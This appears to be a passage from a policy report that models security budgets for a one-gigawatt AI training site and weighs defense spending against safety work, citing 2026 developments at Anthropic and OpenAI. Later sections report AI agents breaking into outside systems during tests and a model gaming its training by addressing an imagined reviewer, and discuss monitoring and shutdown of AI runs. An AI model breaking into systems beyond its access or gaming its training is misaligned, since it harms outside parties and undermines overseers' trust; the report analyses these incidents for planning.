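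Security spending can also grow because an organization has more to protect. The government's classification costs rose by about 80 percent between 2010 and 2017, but the increase doesn't measure how much safer each secret became. In an earlier discussion of the rising costs, the Federation of American Scientists suggested that agencies were probably classifying too much. It also noted that some essential security costs stay the same however much an agency classifies. These fixed costs make security a larger share of a small project's budget than of a large one's, since both may need an alarm center and a vetting office.

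### From a share of staff to a share of money

Anthropic's 8 percent is a share of staff and can't be read as a share of the budget, because AI developers also spend heavily on chips and electricity. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on 4,000 employees, at $500,000 each, and another $18 billion on computing. If 8 percent of the staff work on security, their pay comes to $160 million, or 0.8 percent of the $20 billion budget.

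The developer will also pay for security software, barriers and spare equipment. If it uses 5 percent of its computing to check for tampering, as in the earlier example of a run where it expects tampering every 100 days, that adds $900 million. Security then takes 5.3 percent of the budget, and most of that spending is on computing time, which would not normally appear in the security department's accounts.

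The ASL-3 estimate also assumes a weaker attacker than many owners would need to plan for. It covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and the broad, untargeted operations of states. It excludes states that target the company specifically, and sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. ASL-3 security is meant to prevent theft of model weights, so the estimate does not include what a developer would need to keep a training run going after sabotage.

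The 5 to 10 percent figure comes from the version of Anthropic's policy that preceded its February 2026 rewrite. It applies to a different and easier problem than defending against sabotage by a hostile state.

### How to compare two programs

An analyst can still learn something from past programs by putting their figures on the same basis.

1. Count the extra cost of security. If a remote site costs $300 million more than the one the owner would have chosen without a threat, that $300 million is security spending and the rest of the site is not.
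2. Add what others pay, such as a government that supplies air defense or a landlord who employs the guards.
3. Estimate the work lost to security rules, and calculate the share both with and without it. The estimate will be rough, so it should not disappear into the total.
4. Use the same period for security and for the total, preferably the project's whole life.
5. Keep shares of staff apart from shares of money.
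6. Write down which attackers the program prepared for, and whether it feared theft, sabotage or both.

The period over which the security share is measured can matter more than any of the other choices. Suppose a plant costs $10 billion to build and $1 billion a year to run for ten years, including $200 million for barriers and $50 million a year for guards. The security share is 2 percent during construction, 5 percent in each year of operation and 3.5 percent over the plant's life. An owner who compared the security share of its own construction budget with that of another plant's operating budget might think it was spending far too little, even if the two plants had identical protection.

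### Testing a budget against past shares

The share that a past program spent on security can show that a proposed budget needs an explanation. An AI developer that plans to assign 1 percent of its employees to security, for example, would be well below the share Anthropic thought necessary to stop attackers weaker than a determined state. The developer may have a good reason, such as a cloud host that does most of the security work. If the developer cannot give a good reason, it has probably overlooked something.

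The contest model also provides a check on very large security budgets. Under the lottery rule, a defender whose spending is hidden never spends more than a quarter of V, its loss from a successful attack. Spending 40 percent of a project's budget on hidden protection therefore makes sense only if V is at least 1.6 times the project's budget. V can be that large if the owner would lose a lead over its competitors as well as the project, but the owner should be able to explain the extra value.

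Neither check can tell the owner what the share should be. In the contest model, the best hidden spending on one target is V·*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the target survives. If B is the total budget, the security share is

(V/B)·*p*(1 − *p*), with *p* = θV/(θV + W).

The share therefore depends on the attacker's gain, W, and the effectiveness of defense, θ. The next table gives the best share for a project whose V and total budget are both $1 billion.

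| Attacker's gain W | Best share when θ is 1 | Best share when θ is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| $100 million | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| $1 billion | 25% | 8.3% |
| $10 billion | 8.3% | 25% |

The best share ranges from a tenth of a percent to a quarter of the budget, although the project is the same in every row. An owner facing a $1 billion threat might copy an 8.3 percent share from a program that faced a $100 million threat. If θ were 1 in both cases, the owner would spend only a third of the right amount. If θ were 10 for the owner but 1 for the earlier program, 8.3 percent would be the right share.

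Past programs differ widely on both inputs. Wartime Germany and Japan had an enormous stake in stopping an American atomic bomb, if they knew about it, but little ability to reach the project's plants in Tennessee. A rival of a present-day AI developer may have a smaller stake but much easier access, through the developer's networks. V also varies relative to the budget. Doubling both V and W, with nothing else changed, would double the best share.

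A past share also reflects the priorities of the people who chose it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote that "Speed of accomplishment was paramount", and he applied this to security decisions. In July 1943 he ordered a clearance for J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, although an Army investigator had concluded that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party. Groves considered him essential to the project. A laboratory that was not in a race might have spent more time and money on vetting.

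### What security achieved at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project's counterintelligence agents handled more than 1,000 investigations of suspected subversion and over 1,500 cases of leaked information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. Agents posed as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers, and guarded the leading scientists almost continuously. The Federation also reports that a page of the project's official history, which the Department of Energy withheld by mistake and later released, praises the skill of the agents who worked on espionage.

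They had some successes. In 1943 they helped identify employees of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley who were passing information to the Soviet Union, and the laboratory fired them. In April 1944 the FBI uncovered a Soviet agent's contacts at the Chicago laboratory, but the agent had already sent considerable technical information to the Soviet consulate in New York.

Security at Los Alamos failed. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist on the British team, and David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, both gave information from the laboratory to the Soviet Union. The National Counterintelligence Center judges this to have been the Soviets' most useful espionage of the war, and the project's agents did not learn of it until the late summer of 1945, after the war had ended. More guards at the gate would hardly have helped, because both men were allowed inside.

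Los Alamos also shows why an owner should not divide security money in proportion to each site's cost. The laboratory received only 4 percent of the project's spending, but its designs were among the most valuable things a spy could take. Oak Ridge cost 16 times as much, mostly because it needed huge factories, which a spy could not copy as easily as a design.

The record on sabotage looks better but is harder to interpret. The National Counterintelligence Center calls the protection successful because investigators, who examined every suspicious breakdown, never confirmed a case of sabotage by enemy agents. When the first large magnets at Oak Ridge failed, engineers took one apart and found rust and dirt in its cooling system, which they blamed on the manufacturer. Someone drove nails through electric cables leading to another Oak Ridge plant, and the evidence pointed to disgruntled employees.

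Good security may explain why the project had no confirmed sabotage, but its leaders also found no German or Japanese espionage against it, and enemy agents may never have tried to damage the plants. If they never tried, a much smaller security force would have had the same record, and we can infer little from what the project spent about how much it needed to spend.

The only enemy weapon known to have stopped production was a Japanese balloon carrying bombs, which accidentally hit a power line that supplied Hanford on March 10, 1945. The line was hit many miles from the guards and fences. The bombs did not explode, but the electrical surge set off the safety devices on all three reactors and briefly shut them down.

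## A worked security budget for a one-gigawatt training site

An owner who cannot copy the share of spending that a past program devoted to security can still work out a budget from the stakes. Suppose a company is building a site with 1 gigawatt of computing to train a large AI model, and a successful attack would cost it V = $30 billion. All the stakes in this example are assumptions. The $30 billion is a round figure matching the cost Reuters reported for the first phase of the UAE's AI campus, and cost is only a stand-in for value.

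### Choosing the stakes

Other estimates of the cost per gigawatt are higher. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) cites estimates of about $35 billion from the broker Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia. The chairman of Foxconn, which builds servers, expects a one-gigawatt site with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

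The value at risk could be well above or below any of these figures. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that owning and running a typical 1-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year, or $13 billion if the chips last only three years. If the site's work is worth what it costs, a loss of $30 billion equals between two and four years of work. A loss that large is plausible for an attack that destroys the site, but far too high for one that stops it for a few months, unless the delay also makes the owner lose its lead over a competitor.

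The attacker's gain, W, is much harder to guess, so the example uses three values that loosely represent different attackers: $0.3 billion for criminals or activists, $3 billion for a state acting covertly, and $30 billion for a state at war.

### Results for one part and for five

The next table applies the lottery rule and assumes that a dollar of defense is as effective as a dollar of attack (θ = 1). The site has either one critical part or five that must all survive, such as its grid connection, cooling, control systems, computing halls and training software. Losing any of the five costs the full $30 billion, which is a harsh assumption. "Total cost" is the owner's defense spending plus its expected loss. All sums are in billions of dollars.

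| Parts | W | Hidden defense | Share of V | Survival | Total cost | Visible defense | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 1% | 99% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 8% | 91% | 5.2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 30 | 7.5 | 25% | 50% | 22.5 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 5% | 95% | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 8.5 | 28% | 62% | 19.8 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 | 30 | 2.5 on average | 8% | 8% | 30 | almost 0 | 30 |

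If the site has five critical parts instead of one, the best hidden budget against the middle attacker more than triples, but the site's chance of survival still falls from 91 to 62 percent. In the last row, the site has more parts than the owner can profitably defend. Under the formulas of Kovenock and colleagues, the owner spends $9.8 billion a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, and on average gains nothing from defense.

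An owner who invests in protection first, where attackers can see it, can completely deter the two weaker attackers. Majumdar and Chavan derive the same rule for a one-part site with a fixed repair speed. In their model, existing protection counts toward the total. If existing guards and fences provide as much protection as $1 billion of spending, the owner of a one-part site needs to spend only $2 billion more to deter the $3 billion attacker.

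Visible defenses deter an attacker only if they protect every vulnerable part of the site. In the model in *Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (2018), an attacker who sees the defenses stays away if every vulnerable facility reaches a threshold level of security, and otherwise is certain to attack. An owner who spent $3 billion on each of four vulnerable parts and neglected the fifth would spend $12 billion without deterring an attack.

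The owner can compare these sums with a yearly budget by spreading the cost of the barriers over the life of the building. Epoch AI does this for data center buildings by charging about 13 percent of the price each year. At that rate, $2.5 billion of barriers costs about $320 million a year, or 4 percent of the site's annual cost, and $8.5 billion of barriers costs $1.1 billion a year, or 13 percent of the site's annual cost.

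The 8 percent figure for one part and the middle attacker happens to equal the share of Anthropic's staff in security-adjacent work in 2024, but that is a share of headcount, not of spending.

### What faster repair is worth

If both stakes are proportional to the length of the outage, halving the repair time halves them both. Against the middle attacker, this cuts the owner's total cost from $5.2 billion to $2.6 billion with one part, and from $19.8 billion to $9.9 billion with five. Halving the repair time is therefore worth up to $2.6 billion with one part and $9.9 billion with five.

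Spare chips would be too expensive even at the higher figure. Bernstein attributes $3.4 million of each server rack's $5.9 million cost to computing hardware and the rest to physical infrastructure. At that ratio, a full spare set of computing hardware for a $30 billion site would cost about $17 billion. Spare transformers, pumps and control equipment probably cost far less, and are worth buying if a lack of them would delay repairs.

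If the attacker wants something other than delay, so that W stays at $3 billion while V falls by half, faster repair is worth only $0.6 billion with one part and $5.8 billion with five.

### Which inputs matter most

The table below starts from the site with five parts, hidden defense and the middle attacker, then changes one input at a time. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Change | Defense | Survival | Total cost |
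|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 62% | 19.8 |
| W halved, or θ doubled | 5.6 | 78% | 12.1 |
| W doubled, or θ halved | 10.0 | 40% | 28.0 |
| V halved | 5.0 | 40% | 14.0 |
| V doubled | 11.2 | 78% | 24.2 |
| Three parts | 6.1 | 75% | 13.6 |
| Ten parts | 10.5 | 39% | 28.9 |
| Repair time halved | 4.2 | 62% | 9.9 |
| Defense visible | 15 | 100% | 15.0 |

W and θ share two rows because the owner's best budget depends only on W/θ. If AI tools made each dollar of attack twice as effective, the owner's best budget would be the same as if the attacker had twice as much to gain.

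This ratio probably affects the budget most because it is so uncertain. Doubling V changes the budget by a similar amount, but published costs of a gigawatt differ only by a factor of two, while W could plausibly vary by a factor of 100. Over that range, the total cost for a five-part site runs from $2.9 billion to the site's entire value. The number of critical parts has the next largest effect, and the owner can reduce that number by changing the design.

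With a single part, V hardly matters once it is much larger than W. Doubling V to $60 billion raises the best hidden budget against the middle attacker only from $2.5 billion to $2.7 billion, because that budget can never exceed W/θ. The disagreement between Bernstein and Nvidia therefore has little effect on the result.

V matters much more if the owner has misjudged what an attack would do. Suppose losing one of the five parts stops the site for six months instead of destroying it. With Epoch AI's figure for yearly cost, V is then about $4.3 billion. If W shrinks in the same proportion, the best hidden budget falls from $8.5 billion to $1.2 billion. But if W stays at $3 billion, the owner can profitably defend only two parts, and should redesign the site before buying more protection.

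The survival rates also depend on the attacker spending exactly what the theory predicts, but attackers in the Purdue experiment often spent more. If the middle attacker spends 50 percent more than predicted and the owner doesn't adjust, survival falls from 91 to 87 percent with one part, and from 62 to 50 percent with five.

### What the model leaves out

Attackers usually have to pay for planning, equipment or bribes before an attack can begin. These fixed costs reduce the owner's spending. On the one-part site with the best hidden defense, the weakest attacker expects a profit of only about $30,000 and the middle one about $25 million, so a fixed cost above an attacker's expected profit would keep it away. Fixed costs also make visible deterrence cheaper. If the middle attacker must spend $100 million before it can start, the owner can deter it with $2 billion instead of $3 billion on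 a one-part site, or $11 billion instead of $15 billion on a five-part site.

This saving is probably small for cyberattacks, because Bono puts attackers' fixed cost of adopting AI near zero today. He describes an earlier period when attackers did face such a cost, and heavy investment in AI defenses could provoke them into paying it because their AI would have more defense to wear down.

The threat of retaliation acts like a fixed cost to the attacker, so it also reduces spending on protection. If the middle attacker has a 10 percent chance of being identified and would then face a $2 billion punishment, the expected punishment is $200 million. This lowers the cost of visible deterrence for a one-part site from $3 billion to about $1.7 billion.

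Retaliation can also push spending up, because a rival may attack the site in revenge. In April, Iran threatened to attack the UAE site if the United States carried out its promise to attack Iranian power facilities, according to Thubron, in *Iran threatens to "annihilate" Stargate AI data center backed by OpenAI and Nvidia*. A week earlier, Iran's Revolutionary Guards had threatened 18 American companies with facilities in the region. A data center's owner cannot prevent such an attack by changing its AI work, and a decision in Washington may raise its W overnight.

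State air defense raises θ at no cost to the owner. An owner who is already likely to win should then spend less. With five parts and the middle attacker, doubling θ cuts the best hidden budget from $8.5 billion to $5.6 billion. An owner who would otherwise give up should spend more. Against the strongest attacker, the owner's average spending on five parts rises from $2.5 billion to $4.9 billion if air defense doubles θ, and to $9.8 billion if it quadruples θ. With θ quadrupled, the owner defends the site every time, but the site still survives only a third of the attacks.

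Repeated attacks raise the best budget for durable protection, because the same wall serves in every contest. Suppose the middle attacker strikes three times and the owner restores the site after each loss. The best hidden budget for durable protection then rises from $2.5 billion to $2.8 billion with one part, and from $8.5 billion to $12.3 billion with five. Guards are different because the owner has to pay them again for each contest.

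Repeated attacks are realistic in wartime. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), from a group that studies the environmental effects of conflict, cites a conservative count of 27 wartime attacks on data centers by October 17 and says more have followed. In peacetime, a saboteur may lose access once the owner discovers the first attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists whether repeated sabotage is viable as an open question.

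Uncertainty about W can raise or lower spending. If the owner of a one-part site thinks W is equally likely to be $2 billion or $4 billion, it should visibly spend $4 billion rather than the average of $3 billion, because the extra $1 billion prevents an expected loss of about $2 billion.

With a wider range, deterring every possible attacker costs too much. If all three values of W in the example are equally likely, the best visible budget for one part is $3 billion. This deters the two weaker attackers, but the strongest would still succeed about two-thirds of the time. With five parts, the best budget is $1.5 billion, which deters only the weakest attacker.

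### Criminals and activists

Criminals want money, so their W is roughly the ransom they can expect. Activists may value a shutdown highly but have little to spend on causing one. Against a group that can spend only $100,000, the best defense budget for a one-part site is about $55 million, and the site survives 99.8 percent of the time.

That calculation assumes that a dollar of defense matches a dollar of attack, which is not true of an unguarded cable. On January 3, 2026, an anarchist group in Berlin burned cables connected to a power station with homemade incendiary devices, and blamed AI's energy demands, among other things. Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* reports that about 45,000 households lost power, most of them until January 7. A 1-gigawatt site that stopped for five days would lose about $120 million of work, based on Epoch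 AI's figure for yearly cost. Backup power may be a better answer than guards along miles of cable, but the owner should pay $120 million for it only if several such outages are expected.

Activists have achieved less inside the fence. 24 Kanal's *Напад на центр обробки даних Microsoft* describes a night attack in Amsterdam, where members of Extinction Rebellion threw dozens of balloons filled with a corrosive mixture into a data center construction site. They hoped the mixture would eat away the concrete foundation and rust the steel. The builder, which had an interest in reassuring its customers, said that the foundation was undamaged and the work on schedule.

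The owner therefore ends up with a modest, visible defense, and attackers make few serious attempts. The owner spends $0.3 billion to protect one part or $1.5 billion to protect five, which is 1 to 5 percent of V, and deters nearly everyone in this class. The remaining attacks would mostly hit exposed equipment outside the site.

### A state acting covertly

A state acting covertly has more money and patience, but it wants to avoid blame. On October 18, 2026, someone tried to set fire to a data center in Vilnius, and some claimed that Russia had commissioned the attack. CEOBS thinks the more likely target was equipment for Starlink, the satellite internet service. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage AI projects through insiders who tamper with weights or training data, and through hackers who quietly make a training run less successful.

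Against this attacker, an owner with five critical parts should consider a redesign before spending the $8.5 billion in the table. If the owner reduces the critical parts to three and halves the repair time, the best spending on hidden defense falls to $3.1 billion, survival rises to 75 percent, and the total cost drops from $19.8 billion to $6.8 billion. The redesign is therefore worth buying at any price below $13 billion. It would help less against tampering, because the loss from tampering depends on how soon the owner notices it.

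Fully deterring the same attacker would cost $4.5 billion if the whole defense were visible. But the owner cannot display its monitoring of staff and networks without showing the attacker how to avoid it. The likely equilibrium is therefore a lasting contest in which the owner spends about $3 billion to $4.5 billion, or 10 to 15 percent of the original $30 billion stake. If the defense stays hidden, the attacking state spends about $300 million and succeeds a quarter of the time.

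A defense that defeats every covert method could also lead a rival to attack openly. *Against racing to AGI* warns that a state determined to stop a rival might then have only missiles left, and that using them would risk nuclear escalation.

### A state at war

A state at war may value one site at less than $30 billion, because it has many other targets and a limited stock of weapons. The wartime insurance rates of 6 to 8 percent in the Persian Gulf also suggest a smaller stake. If the contest takes place about once a year, those rates are closer to the 9 percent chance of losing one part to the middle attacker than to the 50 percent chance against the strongest. An owner in the Gulf could therefore reasonably spend a few billion dollars on protection, mainly against drones.

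The $30 billion stake fits a major power that believes the site could decide the war or the race for AI. If the site has one critical part, each side spends $7.5 billion and the site survives half the time. If it has five, the owner's best visible budget is almost nothing, because any amount it could justify spending would barely slow the attacker. A second site that could do all the work would cut the owner's total cost in the one-part case from $22.5 billion to $15 billion. But the $7.5 billion saving is only a quarter of the second site's price, so the owner should build it only if it will also do useful work in peacetime.

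In this case the outcome depends mostly on the owner's government. If air defense and the threat of retaliation are strong enough, the owner faces something like the middle attacker and should protect the site to that level. If they are not, the owner would do better to spend its money on keeping model weights, checkpoints and key staff elsewhere.

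## What defense spending takes from productive and safety work

Protecting the one-gigawatt site against a state acting covertly would cost the owner about $3 billion to $4.5 billion, or roughly $400 million to $600 million a year when spread over the life of the buildings. What the owner gives up to pay for it depends on which parts of its budget it can still cut.

### One budget for building, safety and defense

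Suppose the developer that owns the site has been spending its $10 billion annual budget on building ($9.5 billion) and safety ($500 million). It now needs $500 million a year for defense and cannot raise more money. The table shows four ways to fund the defense, in millions of dollars.

| What the developer cuts | Building loses | Safety loses |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, in proportion | 475 (5%) | 25 (5%) |
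| Everything not under contract, in proportion | 333 (4%) | 167 (33%) |
| Building only | 500 (5%) | 0 |
| Safety only | 0 | 500 (100%) |

In the second row, contracts for the site, its chips and its power tie up $8.5 billion of the building budget. The developer takes a third of whatever is left, so safety loses a third of its money without being singled out. Real developers have similar commitments. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic must book much of its computing capacity years in advance, and cites a tally of agreements worth up to $807 billion over the next decade, some of them conditional.

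The developer should cut whatever does the least good, which may not be what is easiest to cut. Let *v* be the value of the finished model, *q* the chance that it is safe, and *p* the chance that the project survives sabotage. If an unsafe model is worthless to the developer, the project's expected value is *p*·*q*·*v*. The developer divides its budget best when the last dollar spent on defense raises *p* by the same percentage as the last dollar spent on safety work raises *q* and the last dollar spent on productive work raises *v*.

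Suppose spending another $100 million on defense would raise *p* from 90 to 91 percent, while spending it on safety would raise *q* from 80 to 80.5 percent. Defense would then raise the expected value by 1.1 percent and safety by 0.6 percent, so the developer would choose defense.

But an unsafe model can also harm other people. If H is the size of that harm, the project's expected value to everyone is

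*p*[*qv* − (1 − *q*)H].

When *v* and H are both $30 billion, the safety money raises this total by 1.7 percent and the defense money still raises it by only 1.1 percent, so safety is now the better choice. If H is above $120 billion, the expression in brackets is negative, so finishing the project does more harm than good on average, and a stronger defense makes that harm more likely. A developer that does not have to pay for H will tend to spend too much on defense and too little on safety.

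Safety work can also reduce the need for defense. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a state that loses control of its AI endangers every other state, which gives rivals a reason to sabotage a reckless project. If half of the covert attacker's $3 billion stake came from this fear, and good safety work removed that fear, the owner's total cost for a site with five critical parts would fall from $19.8 billion to $12.1 billion. But the rival would need a way to check the safety work, and an inspection might reveal the site's weaknesses.

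### When people and time run out before money

The dollar cost of defense can understate what it takes from other work, because few engineers know a training cluster well enough to isolate its parts without breaking it. Suppose a developer has 60 such engineers, of whom 45 keep training runs going and 15 support safety experiments, and it cannot hire more for a year. If defense requires 12 of them at $500,000 each, their pay is $6 million, or 0.06 percent of a $10 billion budget. But if all 12 come from the safety experiments, those experiments lose 80 percent of their engineering support.

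Security work can also hurt safety work by causing delays, even if no money moves from one to the other. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a developer in a race is willing to give up some safety for a competitive advantage. If security work delays a model by six weeks, such a developer may shorten its safety tests to make up the time.

Funding defense entirely from the budget for building models may not fully protect safety work. Supporters of racing argue that safety researchers need the most capable models, both to study and to help with the research. If they are right, building less also slows some safety work, though it gives researchers more time before the next model arrives.

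### How much a contest wastes

The attacker spends money too, and neither side's spending produces anything except a change in who wins. For a single target under the lottery rule, the two equilibrium budgets add up to

*d* + *a* = V²W/(V + W)² + VW²/(V + W)² = VW/(V + W).

When the stakes are equal, the two sides' total spending is half of V. The expected damage, (1 − *p*)V, equals total spending, since both are VW/(V + W). With both stakes at $30 billion, total spending and expected damage are $15 billion each, which together equal the full value of the site. If W is $3 billion instead, each is about $2.7 billion.

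This calculation treats the attacker's gain as worth nothing to the world. That is reasonable if the attacker only wants to hold back a competitor, but less reasonable if the project really is dangerous.

Larger stakes increase the waste. If a more capable model doubles both stakes, V and W, both sides spend twice as much. If only one stake grows, total spending still rises, but by less. Owners who deflect attacks onto each other add to the waste.

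Both sides could gain by agreeing not to fight. When the owner stands to lose $30 billion (V) and the attacker stands to gain $3 billion (W), the contest costs the owner about $5.2 billion in spending and expected loss, while the attacker expects a profit of only $25 million. The owner could therefore pay the attacker much more than $25 million not to attack and still be better off. But sabotage is often hard to trace, so the owner would struggle to tell whether the attacker was keeping its promise. Paying one rival might also encourage others to make threats.

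### Direct costs, friction and distorted choices

Defense uses resources that the owner could have put into other work, slows down everyone else, and can change what the owner builds.

Direct spending includes computing as well as guards and walls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the activity it monitors. If a quarter of the site's yearly cost of $8.5 billion goes to running models that need this monitoring, the monitoring would cost about $425 million a year, as much as protecting the site from a state acting covertly.

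Friction is the time that people and machines lose to security rules. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any job that runs code written by a model, and its engineers had to review existing jobs one at a time to decide which could resume. When a monitor raises a top-priority alarm, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false before they are expected to pause the activity. If false alarms stopped a run for six hours a week, the run would lose almost 4 percent of its time.

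Reliable measurements of the research lost to this friction are hard to find. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. Leo Szilard claimed that secrecy delayed the Manhattan Project by 18 months, but this was one critic's estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues list the balance between security and productivity among the "wicked problems" of AI policy, meaning problems with no clear test of success.

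A developer could measure how a secure cluster affects its own research by moving teams to it one after another. It can count the experiments each team finishes before and after the move, then compare the change with that of teams still waiting. It should choose the order at random, because otherwise the first teams to move may differ from the rest. It should also keep counting for several months, since some of the early loss will come from learning the new system.

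Security needs distort an owner's other decisions, and the resulting losses are the hardest to see. An owner may choose a remote site with expensive power, split a campus that would work better as one, or train a smaller model because only a small cluster is secure enough. If a safer location adds 10 percent to the site's yearly cost, the owner pays an extra $850 million a year. That is more than the entire defense budget above, but it appears in the accounts as rent and electricity.

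Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is replacing some outside software with its own versions. This removes a route for tampering, but the company has to maintain programs that outsiders used to maintain.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI gave up in 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in early April 2026 and took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

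On August 7, OpenAI paused internal activities that involved Astra, an unreleased model, and did not meet the company's new security requirements, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted a large run on August 28 but was still holding back some smaller experiments in September.

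OpenAI was worried mainly about its own models. During a test in July, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and later tests suggested that Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. Anthropic was concerned about its growing use of AI agents, but it also thought its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Its effort began months before it disclosed that its models had gained access to outside systems during tests.

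The closest case to defense against a rival came in October, when Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the first stage of training for a new model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks for security and safety work and said that no specific incident had caused it, according to Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The two announcements may describe overlapping delays.

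Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because leading US developers are often only a few months apart. He put the gap between US and Chinese models at six to 12 months, so six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of it. Leaving a one-gigawatt site idle for six weeks would cost almost $1 billion, but Anthropic's chips did not have to stand idle. Smaller research projects continued, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, although the company also postponed some product launches.

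In these cases, defense took resources mostly from product work and training, while safety teams gained people. Mathur reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from work on training and running models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. OpenAI's pause also held up safety experiments on Astra, but the company gave them priority when it moved work to the new secure environments.

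Neither company was responding to a known attempt to disrupt its training. A developer that knew of such an attempt would have less reason to stop a run, because the saboteur wants delay. The developer might instead keep the run going and take engineers from safety work.

Public pressure may also have affected the decisions. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if needed, and Fortune (2026) reports that some in the industry saw the summer pauses as a direct result. The pauses are good evidence that security requirements can delay advanced training for weeks, even at well-funded companies, but they don't help an owner estimate the cost of protecting a site against a hostile state.

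### Security measures that also make AI safer

Some security spending also counts as safety spending, so it takes nothing from safety work. Anthropic's safety roadmap defines security as preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models and treats alignment, or making models behave as intended, as a separate goal. But one measure can serve both, as the table shows.

| Measure | Effect on a rival's sabotage | Effect on harm by the developer's own model | Type |
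|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on access to weights and clusters | Stop many intruders and insiders | Keep the model away from systems it does not need | Shared |
| Isolated environments with no internet access | Make remote attacks harder | Contain a model that misbehaves | Shared |
| Monitoring of AI agents | Can reveal an agent that a rival controls | Detects unauthorized actions | Shared |
| Review of training data and tasks | Can find poisoned material | Finds tasks that reward cheating | Shared |
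| Older checkpoints | Undo tampering | Undo training that taught bad behavior | Shared |
| Guards, concrete and interceptors | Stop or weaken physical attacks | None | Defense only |
| Spare transformers and backup power | Shorten outages | None | Defense only |
| Dispersal | Limits the loss from one strike | None, and may make a shutdown harder | Defense only |
| Alignment training | Little | Makes harmful behavior less likely | Safety only |

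In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a version of Mythos and resumed from an earlier checkpoint for safety reasons. The model had begun to game its training, for example by writing notes to an imagined reviewer.

Most cybersecurity measures also help with safety, so an owner worried about hackers and insiders can expect a good part of its defense spending to serve both purposes. Physical protection against threats such as drones is almost entirely defensive, so little of that spending helps with safety.

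Even shared measures have to cover the right places. Anthropic's spring effort tightened access and isolation across the company, but the company admits that the effort did not adequately cover safety tests, especially those run by outside partners. In the incidents it disclosed in July, a partner had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet, and Anthropic's models used the connection to break into real systems. Better protection of Anthropic's own clusters would not have prevented these break-ins.

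Some defenses can also make an AI system harder to control. Software that keeps a run going when machines fail, or a second site that takes over automatically, protects against a saboteur but could hinder staff trying to stop a dangerous run. The owner needs a way to shut down every copy at once, and has to guard it closely because a saboteur would want to use it too.

A company that budgets for defense and safety separately may buy too few measures that serve both. Suppose an isolated cluster costs $100 million and is worth $70 million for defense and $60 million for safety. Neither department would buy it alone, although it is worth $130 million to the company. If a measure is worth buying for safety alone, the company should not count it as a cost of defense.

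### Defense spending compared with safety research

Figures for spending on safety research are scarce. One of the best known is OpenAI's promise to give 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. *Against racing to AGI* cites a report that OpenAI never kept the promise and notes that the company disbanded the team in 2024.

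Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express, though this includes the cost of serving customers. A developer with the same spending that gave a fifth of its computing to safety research would spend about $3.6 billion a year on it, at least six times the yearly cost of protecting the site against a state acting covertly. If it gave only 2 percent, it would spend about $360 million a year, less than the cost of that protection.

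A defense budget of $500 million would pay for 1,000 additional safety employees for a year at $500,000 each, but few developers could find that many qualified people, even if they canceled the defense budget to hire them. A developer that wants to protect its safety work should therefore reserve named engineers and time on its secure clusters for it, as well as money.
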